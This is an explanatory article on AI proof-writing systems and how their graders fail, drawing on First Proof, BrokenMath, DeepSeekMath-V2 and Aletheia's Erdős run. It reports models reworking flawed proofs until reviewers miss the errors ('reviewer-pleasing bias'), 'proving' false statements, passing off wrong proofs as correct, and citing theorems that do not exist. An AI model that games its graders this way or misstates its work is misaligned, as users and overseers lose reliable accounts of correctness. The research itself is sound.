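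Even the verified solution answers a different question from the one the challenge posed. Problem 4 concerns a quantity Φ that depends on the roots of a polynomial, and a way of combining two polynomials *p* and *q* into a third, *r*. It asks whether

1/Φ(*r*) ≥ 1/Φ(*p*) + 1/Φ(*q*)

holds for all polynomials of the same degree whose roots are all real. The pipeline answered no. The official answer, which Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) give with a proof in *First Proof*, is yes.

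The two papers define Φ differently. For each root, the original definition subtracts every other root from it, adds the reciprocals of these differences and squares the sum. Φ is the total of these squares over all roots. The pipeline's version multiplies the reciprocals for each root instead, adds the products over all roots and squares only the final sum. For a polynomial with roots 0 and 2, the reciprocals are −½ and ½. The original definition gives ¼ + ¼ = ½, and the pipeline's version gives (−½ + ½)² = 0.

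The altered Φ is 0 for every polynomial of degree two or more with distinct roots, which should make a reader suspicious of the question. The pipeline found its counterexample in degree one, where there is no other root to subtract. The product is then empty and equals 1 by convention, so the inequality becomes 1 ≥ 2. The original definition uses a sum, and an empty sum is 0, so it doesn't produce this contradiction. The pipeline had correctly refuted the altered claim, and the people who checked the proof accepted it as an answer to Problem 4. Their paper doesn't explain where the altered formula came from. Its version of March 7, 2026, about three weeks after the organizers released the official answers, still reports the statement as false.

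*Designing an Agentic Tool for AI-Assisted Mathematical Proofs* (Wolz, 2026) proposes a system that addresses this kind of error. A person confirms the interpretation of the problem before the solver starts, and the system keeps a list of small consequences to test that would fail under a common misreading. Calculating Φ for the roots 0 and 2 would be one such test. The loop may stop only when these tests pass, no serious objection remains and every non-trivial claim has evidence attached. Otherwise the system revises the proof or passes it to a person. Wolz drew on his own runs on the First Proof questions, which produced proofs of varying quality, but the complete design has no measured results.

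### The AI co-mathematician

Google's AI co-mathematician gives people more chances to intervene. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace in which a coordinating agent talks to the user and assigns work to other agents. Before work on a solution begins, the coordinator asks what the user wants. In a demonstration about moving a sofa-shaped region around corners, it asks which variant of the problem to attempt and whether any proven upper bound would be enough. The user then approves the research question and a list of goals.

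Each goal gets at least one workstream, with its own coordinator and specialized agents that search the literature, write code or prove statements. A workstream ends in a report, which the same group of AI reviewers examines in each round. The report is complete only when all of them approve it. If the coordinator can't get approval, it can escalate the problem, and the user sees the unfinished report with a warning. The user can also read partial results and send instructions at any time.

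The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by generators and equations, called relations, that the generators satisfy. The question was whether every finite group has a finite description in which removing any single relation makes the group infinite. The system began one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. It returned a proof in which a reviewer had found a flaw. Lackenby found the proof's strategy clever and saw how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes.

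In a closed loop, Lackenby would never have seen that proof, because the grader had correctly rejected it. A loop that shows people only accepted results loses useful failures along with useless ones. Users do not always have to fill a gap, however. Gergely Bérczi posed a conjecture about the coefficients of a certain expansion. The system calculated that the statement fails in the first two cases, changed it to exclude them, and produced a proof that its reviewers accepted. Bérczi could see that the statement had changed. The proof was still under human review when Zheng and colleagues published their paper in May 2026.

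| System | People's part before solving | People's part during solving | People's part afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | Choose and state the problem | None in the basic cycle | Check the output and write the papers |
| Citation-checking pipeline | Choose the problem | None in the automated run | Check selected proofs |
| AI co-mathematician | Approve the question and goals | Send instructions or answer requests for help | Read annotated reports and request another review |
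| AI co-mathematician, benchmark mode | Enter the question | None | Compare the final answer with the known one |

The mode in the last row is almost a closed loop, except that people wrote the problems and know the answers. In this mode, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48 percent) from the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19 percent on its own. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the parallel workstreams, the reviews and the tools, but they didn't limit the number of model calls, so part of it may come from the extra compute.

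### What the stopping rule selects for

When a solver must revise its proof until the grader accepts, the loop can end with either a correct proof or a wrong one whose errors the grader doesn't detect. If the solver can find a correct proof, the loop often ends there. If it can't, or if the statement is false, it can only submit wrong proofs, and each further round is another chance for one to be accepted.

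Revising a solution in response to a grader's objections selects more strongly for errors the grader misses than drawing fresh candidates does. A fresh candidate contains whatever errors the solver happens to make, while revision removes the errors the grader pointed out and leaves the ones it missed. The objections also give the solver information about what the grader checks. If the grader keeps questioning one calculation, the solver can correct it or replace it with a vague appeal to a known theorem that draws no objection. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the loop discards the versions that the grader rejects.

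Zheng and colleagues saw this happen in the AI co-mathematician and call it "reviewer-pleasing bias". When an agent couldn't repair a flawed argument, it sometimes revised the argument until the reviewers could no longer detect the remaining errors. People also found such arguments hard to untangle. Zheng and colleagues describe the behavior as relatively rare but give no rate. The co-mathematician runs on standard commercial models without custom training, so the pressure to satisfy the reviewers within a session was enough to produce the behavior.

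Requiring every reviewer to approve makes acceptance stricter, but it helps less if the reviewers are similar models that miss the same errors. The requirement also makes the loop more likely to never end. Zheng and colleagues report cycles of revision and rejection, known informally as a "death spiral", in which the reasoning became increasingly detached from reality. A limit on the number of rounds stops both this decline and the search for a wrong proof that the reviewers will accept. A limit that is too low also cuts off correct proofs that need several repairs. What the system does when the rounds run out matters just as much. Aletheia can return nothing and the co-mathematician can show a warning, whereas a best-of-n system that always submits its highest-rated candidate will submit a wrong proof if it has no correct one.

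Errors that survive this process can be hard even for specialists to find. The organizers of First Proof tried their questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think before releasing them, with one attempt per prompt and no revision. For a geometry question about smoothing a surface made of flat faces, one solution smoothed the surface near each corner and edge and then glued the pieces together. The mathematician who set the question suspected a gap from the start but found the error only after careful reading. The proof assumed that the regions around the edges and the corners could be kept apart. Another question asked for a single function that works for every member of a family, but some solutions chose a different function for each member, which is a much easier problem with a known solution. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the model noted the substitution in some cases but not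 all.

### BrokenMath: proofs of false theorems

A false statement is a useful test of a solver, because any proof of it must be wrong. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions. They gave GPT-5-mini each problem with its solution and asked for a plausible but demonstrably false version. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medalist refined the wording and threw out meaningless or obviously false versions. This left 504 statements, 321 from proof problems and 183 from problems with a final answer.

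Some altered problems require a proof of a wrong numerical answer. In one competition problem, the solver had to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. In the altered version, the solver must prove that the difference is 40. Other alterations reverse a conclusion. A problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad required a proof that a certain polynomial has at least one nonreal root, and the altered version requires a proof that all its roots are real.

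Petrov and colleagues then asked ten models to prove the false statements. A response failed if the model missed the flaw and produced a "proof". They call this sycophancy, the tendency to accept a user's claim uncritically. GPT-5-mini judged each response three times, with access to the original problem, and the majority vote decided the result. On 250 responses that people had labeled, this vote agreed with them 95 percent of the time. The table shows seven of the ten models. Its last two columns cover only the proof problems, split by whether the model could solve the original version.

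| Model | "Proved" the false statement, all problems | Proof problems, original solved | Proof problems, original not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

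All ten models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Models that solved more of the original problems were generally less likely to offer proofs of false ones, with a correlation of −0.62. But GPT-5 failed more than twice as often on problems whose original version was too hard for it to solve, which is a bad sign for open research problems. The benchmark stops at undergraduate level, so it doesn't measure how these two effects balance out in research.

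In an experiment that comes close to a closed loop, Petrov and colleagues asked a model to invent a theorem, secretly replaced its answer with a false statement from the benchmark, and asked it to prove "its own" theorem. Failure rates rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. A developer who uses one model as both proposer and solver could avoid some of these failures by giving the solver the statement in a new session, with no sign of its origin.

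Petrov and colleagues also used two Qwen models to test whether grading and revision help. In the best-of-n version, the model wrote four responses and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. In the other, it repeatedly checked and revised a single response.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 55.6% | 65.1% |
| Best of four, chosen by the same model | 50.2% | 56.5% |
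| Repeated checking and revision | 43.1% | 57.5% |

Both methods reduced the failures, so revision doesn't always make proofs more deceptive. But the smaller model still "proved" 43 percent of the false statements after checking its own work. The best-of-four result also measures how much the grader contributed to the failures. For the smaller model, a perfect judge would have lowered the rate to about 43 percent, because the other statements had at least one acceptable response among the four. The model's own choices left the rate at about 50 percent, so in roughly 7 percent of cases it chose a false proof when an acceptable response was available.

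Telling the models to check the statement before trying to prove it also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by 34.1 points, mostly because it more often proved the original theorem without mentioning that the statement it had received was false. A human reader may welcome such a repair, but in a closed loop the grader could accept the proof of the repaired theorem and the system could record the false statement as proved, unless the system also compares the two statements.

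### The verdict as a reward

When a solver revises a proof to satisfy a grader, only that proof changes. When the grader's verdict is used as the training reward, the solver also learns whatever got wrong proofs accepted and carries it into later work. The next grader then checks proofs from a solver that has already practiced on a similar grader.

This can also happen with human graders. Petrov and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which traced sycophancy to human feedback and to reward models (models trained to predict people's ratings), because both favor persuasive but untruthful answers. In the R-Zero experiments, the majority vote that served as the grader became less accurate while the solver kept earning rewards for matching it. Benchmark scores fell only later, so a developer who watched only those scores would have noticed the problem late.

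To detect when a solver is learning to get proofs accepted without producing more correct ones, a developer needs a second measure of correctness that isn't used in the reward. Suppose the grader accepts 40 of 100 proofs early in training, and experts find that 36 of the 40 are correct. Later it accepts 60 of 100, and experts still find only 36 correct. The acceptance rate has risen by half, but precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct, has fallen from 90 to 60 percent.

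The training experiment in BrokenMath shows why the second measure should be independent. Petrov and colleagues generated more than 30,000 responses from Qwen3-4B, half of them to altered problems, and trained the model on some of the responses that their GPT-5-mini judging procedure rated as good. The trained model "proved" 51.0 percent of the benchmark's false statements, down from 55.6 percent, and solved somewhat more of the original problems. The same judging procedure scored the false-statement test. The improvement amounts to about 23 of 504 statements, and the procedure's verdicts had differed from human verdicts on about 5 percent of responses. Some of the gain could therefore come from answers that suit the judging procedure better, and only human grading of responses from before and after training could show how much.

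## How reliably language models grade proofs

Petrov and colleagues measured 95 percent agreement between their judge and human labels, but a single agreement figure doesn't show how many of a grader's errors are wrong proofs passed and how many are correct proofs rejected. Suppose experts find 80 of 100 proofs correct and 20 wrong, and a grader agrees with them on 95. Its false-accept rate is 0 if all five disagreements are correct proofs it rejected, but 25 percent if all five are wrong proofs it passed. The difference matters most on open problems, where most candidates are wrong. If only 5 of 100 candidates are correct, a grader that passes a quarter of the wrong ones will accept about 24 wrong proofs along with the five correct ones.

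### Ways to grade a written proof

Grading is easiest with a reference solution, because the grader can compare the candidate with a proof that experts already accept. But the comparison can mislead the grader when the candidate takes a different route. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that, for a problem about random processes in the June 2026 round of First Proof, one system found a valid proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. A grader that only matched steps against the human proof would have rejected it. An open problem has no reference solution, so the grader has to find the errors unaided, as a journal referee does.

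Developers usually give the grader a rubric that defines what counts as a complete proof. The rubric in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives no credit for citing a theorem from a paper unless the solution also proves it. The citation-checking pipeline of Meng and colleagues instead required a reference for every non-trivial claim. DeepSeek's rule stops a solver from hiding a gap behind an invented or misquoted theorem. It suits competition problems, which need little outside theory, but a research proof would be far too long if it had to prove every result it used.

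A grader can also check one step at a time and try to back each objection with evidence such as a counterexample. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes how this can go wrong on a proof that Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, wrote for Problem 7 of First Proof's February round. The first of the proof's two arguments had a well-hidden fatal error, and the second relied on the first. GPT-5.4 had difficulty giving a precise refutation of the faulty step because counterexamples are hard to find on the web and lie outside what the model knows.

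The same proof also invited a false objection because it treated certain symmetry groups as groups of matrices. Specialists in this area assume this by convention, but it isn't true of all such groups. A grader without guidance is likely to object to that assumption and miss the real error. The researchers therefore cut the text down to the first argument and stated the assumption explicitly, to test whether the system could find the real error. This preparation isn't possible in a closed loop, because nobody knows where the error is.

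Since a model's verdict varies from one reading to the next, developers often combine several. They can follow the majority or require every reading to pass. Suppose a single reading passes 30 percent of wrong proofs and rejects 10 percent of correct ones, and that the readings are independent:

| Rule | Wrong proofs passed | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of five readings | 16% | 1% |
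| All five readings must pass | 0.2% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates false accepts here, but it also rejects many correct proofs. The readings may not be independent, however. At the other extreme, the model misses the error in 30 percent of the wrong proofs on every reading and catches the errors in the rest every time. All three rules then pass 30 percent of the wrong proofs. A developer can't tell from five approvals whether the proof is correct or contains an error that the model always misses.

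### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the grader's objections

The Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeekMath-V2 around a grader that works without reference solutions. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had an earlier DeepSeek model write candidates. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. The team then trained a model, the verifier, to read a problem and a proof, list the faults it finds and give a score. If the mathematicians' score is *s* and the verifier's is *t*, the verifier's reward is

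1 − |*t* − *s*|,

as long as it keeps to the required format.

A verifier can earn this reward in full while citing an error that doesn't exist. If the mathematicians gave a proof 0 because its third step fails, a verifier that also gives 0 but invents an error in the first step still gets the full reward. In a loop that revises proofs, that objection would lead the solver to repair a sound step. Shao and colleagues therefore used reports that mathematicians had graded to train a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's report and judges whether the faults exist and justify the score. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with an invented fault could earn nothing.

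The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for testing, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. These ratings are not an independent check, because the meta-verifier had supplied part of the training reward. The change also targets false objections more than false accepts, because if the verifier overlooks an error and gives the proof a score of 1, its report contains no objection to check.

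The team next trained a solver to write a proof and then grade it by the same rubric, with the verifier's score as part of its reward. Without special training, the solver tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a rating of the self-assessment. A solver that writes a wrong proof earns 0.24 if it admits the error and describes the faults accurately, and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. But if the verifier mistakes the wrong proof for a correct one, the solver can still earn the full 1.0.

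As the solver improved, the verifier needed new examples of difficult proofs, and mathematicians took longer to label them. Shao and colleagues automated the labeling too. The verifier writes several reports on each new proof, and the meta-verifier checks every objection by majority vote. If enough reports with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no objection survives, the proof gets a 1. The system discards the remaining cases or passes them to people. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and the labels agreed well with expert judgment in the team's quality checks. However, if the verifier misses an error in every report, the system labels the proof "correct" and trains the next verifier on that label.

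For each of the hardest problems, the finished model first wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs with eight reports from that proof's checks, preferably ones that listed faults, and wrote one revised proof for each proof-report pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

Sixty-four approvals are strong evidence about a single proof if the readings are independent. Even if each reading had a 90 percent chance of missing an error, a flawed proof would have only about a 0.12 percent chance of passing all 64. But the search needs only one proof to pass, and 16 rounds can produce 8,192 revised proofs. If all of them were wrong and their errors were equally easy to miss, about ten would pass by luck.

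Mathematicians graded the method's highest-scoring proofs on competition problems and found complete solutions to 20 of 24: five of six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model typically identified real faults in its own work. Shao and colleagues do not give a false-accept rate. The sample is also small. If only 86 percent of the proofs a loop accepted were correct, it would still produce 20 correct proofs in a row about 5 percent of the time.

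### Precision on open Erdős problems

The most direct measurement of a loop's precision on research problems comes from Google DeepMind. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on all 700 problems listed as open on Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website in early December 2025. Aletheia's own verifier decided which answers to return, and mathematicians then examined every returned answer.

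| Outcome | Number | Share of the 200 graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Answers that passed the automated verifier | 212 | – |
| Answers too ambiguous to grade | 12 | – |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct and addressing the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |
| New full or partial solutions | 4 | 2% |

Each of the last two rows counts part of the row above it. The loop's precision was 31.5 percent when answers were judged on logic alone, and 6.5 percent when they also had to address the question Erdős had meant to ask. The human graders may have lost some accuracy in the first selection because they worked quickly to leave specialists a manageable number of answers. Most of these first graders did not specialize in the relevant fields. They reduced the pool to 27 candidates, which the specialists then examined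 carefully.

The study also allows a rough estimate of the false-accept rate. Excluding the 12 ambiguous answers and the 63 correct ones leaves 625 problems. If each of these ended with one wrong candidate, the verifier passed 137 of the 625, or 22 percent. If it also rejected some correct candidates, there were fewer wrong ones and the rate was higher. The figure covers the whole cycle of checking and revision, so the rate for a single reading may be much lower. For example, a verifier that misses an error in 5 percent of readings has a 23 percent chance of passing it at least once in five independent readings.

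A rate of 22 percent on the Erdős problems is compatible with Aletheia's 98.3 percent accuracy on the olympiad answers it returned. A grader can miss many wrong proofs and still have high precision if most of the proofs it receives are correct. If a solver finds correct proofs for 95 of 100 problems, and the grader passes all of those and one of the five wrong ones, precision is 99 percent. The Erdős problems gave the grader many more wrong candidates to catch. Feng and colleagues also note in their paper on Aletheia's design that the Erdős run used a substantially weaker base model than the one from January 2026. A newer model might do better on the same list, but a score on competition problems can't show by how much.

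Nobody graded the candidates that the verifier rejected, so the number of correct proofs among them is unknown. Other AI systems solved six more problems from Bloom's list between the initial evaluation and the paper's release. For each of those six, Aletheia may have found a correct proof and rejected it, or may never have found one.

Most of the 50 answers that were technically correct but didn't address the intended problem came from ambiguous terms. In number theory, for example, "convolution" can refer to two ways of combining functions. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the team hadn't given them to Aletheia. A developer can easily fix this by including the conventions in the prompt. Other misreadings were harder to prevent. In problem 75, the website had copied Erdős's wording accurately, but Erdős had stated the problem wrongly. Aletheia solved the problem as he had written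 it, and the team learned only from outside experts that he must have meant something else.

Checking novelty took longer than checking the proofs. The count of new solutions fell from nine to four as the team and outside experts found earlier work. Of the 13 meaningful answers, five identified a published solution and four rediscovered one. Problem 397 is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises.

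### First Proof in February 2026

In the Erdős study, the developer chose the problems and graded the answers. First Proof separates the two roles by taking its problems from mathematicians outside the AI companies. For the first round, Abouzaid and colleagues published ten questions with encrypted answers, then released the answers about a week later. Anyone could take part. The organizers did not control how much people helped the models or formally grade the entries.

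In their own trials, with nothing filtering the output, publicly available models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A nearly identical proof for problem 9 already existed. A sketch of a proof for problem 1 had also been on the mathematician Martin Hairer's website, but the models failed to fill in its gaps.

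OpenAI used an unreleased model and considerably more checking. Its staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked for clarifications after expert feedback, and in some cases picked the best of several attempts. They also passed the proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, partly for verification. On February 14, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced that six of the ten solutions had "a high chance of being correct". Six days later, the company still considered five of them (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) likely to be correct. It had concluded from the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, even though a second model and human experts had taken part in the process.

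The round has no official score. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, estimated that AI had solved around six to eight of the ten problems across all entries (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). Hairer told Johnson that it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that an AI-written proof is right, and that a model "doesn't write in an honest way".

### First Proof in June 2026

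The second round had formal grading. Abouzaid and colleagues collected ten new problems whose authors had unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They first tried the problems on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at high settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none solved any. The organizers then ran four systems themselves, without human help and for up to 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call public models repeatedly and combine their output.

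Thirty specialists did the grading, most of it during a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, and the organizers settled on one verdict. Referees were to treat an error as minor if a mathematician in the field could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the correction. Bad writing or missing citations could not lower a correct proof's rating below "minor revisions". In the table, the first two ratings count as a pass.

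| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because repeated server errors stopped it on problem 6. Momus also had technical trouble, so its score may understate what it can do. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, five of them as essentially flawless, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. At least five of the 22 solutions that failed contained an admission that the proof was incomplete. Half of the other 34 passed. That rate is higher than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, but the First Proof organizers knew that every problem had a short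 proof, and every system was supposed to submit something for each one.

Extra checking helped ProofCouncil, a system that consults models from several companies when it gets stuck. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the system cost about $350 per problem, compared with $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. Of the nine problems that both systems answered, ProofCouncil solved six and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four. The benefit is clearer on problem 4, a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes that no system solved. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was nearly the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, which contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil spent $951 on the problem and returned a partial result, clearly labeled as one, which wastes much less of a mathematician's time than a theorem that turns out not to exist.

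The referees also repeatedly found that the wrong proofs worked out routine steps in meticulous detail but passed quickly over the hardest one, either calling it "standard" or citing a paper that did not contain the result. Such proofs are difficult for a grader that works step by step, because a proof with 39 correct steps and one missing idea looks almost complete, even though the missing idea may be all that made the problem hard. In ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 5, the crucial citation concerned a property that holds almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero), but the proof used it as if it held everywhere. The organizers noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

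Some correct proofs also had citation problems. Although the harnesses tried to check their citations, three correct solutions to problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who wrote the problem, and two of them didn't cite it, even though they reused his labels for the objects in the proof. A grader that looks only for logical errors will pass such a proof, so a developer has to check attribution separately.

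### Shared blind spots

A second grader adds little if it misses the same errors as the first, or if the solver makes the errors it misses. Verdicts from the June round suggest that systems built on the same model get similar results. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness, which runs on it, passed the same five problems and failed the same five, although the harness cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil, which also uses other companies' models, got the same verdict as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on seven of nine problems, and Momus, which uses a Gemini model, did so on six of ten. Some of this overlap arises because every system is more likely to fail on hard problems. Ten problems are too few to separate the effect of difficulty from that of a shared model.

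The referee reports provide better evidence, because they describe the errors. Problem 3 starts from a list of weights that add up to 1, each of which counts with probability *p*. It asks for which values of *p* the total of the counted weights reaches *p* with probability at least *p*. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both relied on two lemmas, one comparing unequal weights with equal ones and the other handling the equal case. Both cited literature for their lemmas, but the referees did not find the results there. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version of the comparison lemma. A slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open. The harness cost about forty times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on this problem ($637 versus $16) but made the same error.

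ProofCouncil avoided those lemmas. It proved the inequality for some families of values, such as *p* = 1/*k* for every positive whole number *k*, and found counterexamples for others. It passed with minor revisions. Its use of other models may have helped, but its design and prompts also differ, so one problem can't show which of these differences mattered.

Errors vary even when the model stays the same. On problem 5, ProofCouncil produced a flawless proof, the UCLA harness flagged a gap it had not closed, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro presented an incorrect proof as complete. A second reading by the same model can therefore catch errors that depend on the approach taken, but it is less likely to catch a false lemma that the model mistakes for a known theorem.

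Graders may also show self-preference, which is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of a related model, more favorably than equally good work from elsewhere. The untrained solver in DeepSeekMath-V2 was too lenient when it wrote and graded a proof in one response, but this doesn't establish self-preference because the solver might have been just as lenient toward other models' proofs.

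Testing whether a model grades its own proofs too leniently requires at least two models and human verdicts on which proofs are wrong. Suppose model A passes 20 of 100 wrong proofs of its own, but only 10 of 100 wrong proofs by model B. This could mean that A is biased toward its own work or that A's errors are harder to spot. If B also passes 20 of A's wrong proofs and 10 of its own, the difficulty of spotting A's errors is enough to explain the gap. If B passes only 10 of A's, A is probably too lenient on its own proofs, either because it is biased toward its own style or because the misconceptions that led to the errors also affect its grading. Hiding the author's name doesn't remove either cause.

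The same concern applies when developers use their own grader to compare models. Shao and colleagues tested DeepSeekMath-V2 against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 competition-style problems, and their model did better in all five areas of mathematics. Their own verifier judged each proof by a majority of eight readings, and DeepSeekMath-V2, unlike the other two models, had learned to write proofs that this verifier accepts. The comparison may still be right, and the expert grading on olympiad problems supports the claim that DeepSeekMath-V2 is strong, but the size of its lead on the 91 problems is uncertain.

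### Limits of human grading

All these measurements compare models against human verdicts, which also contain errors. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original proof for Erdős problem 1051. Four accepted it with minor corrections, while the fifth rejected it because an important step relied only on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences". They still disagreed after discussing it, so Feng and colleagues used a different proof from another run. A model grader that rejected the original proof would have disagreed with the majority but agreed with one specialist.

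First Proof's referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim that was probably true but that nobody had proved in the literature. Scientific American gave the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten because some answers fell near the line between minor and major revisions. A developer who trains a grader on such verdicts has to choose a threshold first. DeepSeek's rubric gives a proof with minor errors 0.5, whereas First Proof counts it as a pass.

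Specialists who have time to study a proof are still more reliable than the automated graders in these studies, but models can point out problems the specialists would otherwise miss. Before DeepSeek automated its labeling, it had the verifier write several reports on each proof so that the mathematicians could check specific objections instead of searching for errors themselves. Such reports help reviewers confirm errors faster. They can also make reviewers less likely to look for errors that no report mentions, so some reviewers should read a sample of proofs without the reports.

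Models can also help correct claims that a result is new. A claim that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an open problem, Problem 333, briefly attracted attention on social media. Aletheia had already found a published solution, which the DeepMind team used to correct the claim.

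## What a machine-checked proof guarantees and what it leaves open

A language model that grades a written proof may overlook a gap or mistake a false lemma for a known theorem. Lean avoids both mistakes because it checks every step and every lemma. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". That is true of the theorem as written in Lean, but Lean checks neither the original problem statement, which mathematicians wrote in ordinary mathematical language, nor the 166-page paper in which they are reading the solution.

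### How Lean checks a proof

Lean represents a proof as an object that has to fit the statement it proves. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", an author writes a function that takes a pair and swaps its two parts. Lean checks that the function returns a proof of B followed by a proof of A, whatever A and B are.

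Real proofs are far too long to write out in this form. People and models instead write tactics, short commands such as "simplify both sides" or "use induction", and Lean runs them to build the full object. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, then checks the finished object against a fixed set of logical rules. The check does not depend on how the object was made, so the kernel will reject a faulty one whether it came from a tactic with a bug or a model that guessed thousands of times. Users have to trust the kernel, but not the much larger software around it or the model that wrote the proof.

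An author can still leave a hole in a proof. The command "sorry" skips a step, and Lean compiles the file with only a warning. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a badly chosen axiom lets the author prove anything. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and the list also shows any use of "sorry". *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements of famous problems, accepts a solution only if it contains no "sorry" and uses no axioms beyond three standard ones. Under these axioms, roughly, two statements are equal if each implies the other, and an author may pick an element from any nonempty collection and treat equivalent objects as equal after grouping them together.

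When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions it uses and the axioms on the list, unless Lean itself has a bug. The risk of such a bug mattering is small when a person writes the proof in good faith, but greater when an AI system tries anything that might pass. Epoch AI gave this risk as one reason for not using Lean in its collection of open problems, since Lean is younger than other programming platforms and probably still has obscure bugs that models could exploit.

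### True theorems that say too little

The conjecture in the invented example at the start was that infinitely many primes leave the remainder 1 when divided by 4. A correct formal version says:

For every *n* there is a *p* such that *p* > *n*, *p* is prime, and *p* leaves remainder 1.

A translator could easily write this instead:

For every *n* there is a *p* such that, if *p* > *n* and *p* is prime, then *p* leaves remainder 1.

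The second version is trivially true because *p* can be 0. Since 0 is never greater than a natural number *n*, the condition after "if" fails, and an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean will accept a one-line proof that has nothing to do with primes. If the file is titled "Infinitely many primes with remainder 1", a reader who sees only the title and Lean's verdict will believe that the system has proved the conjecture.

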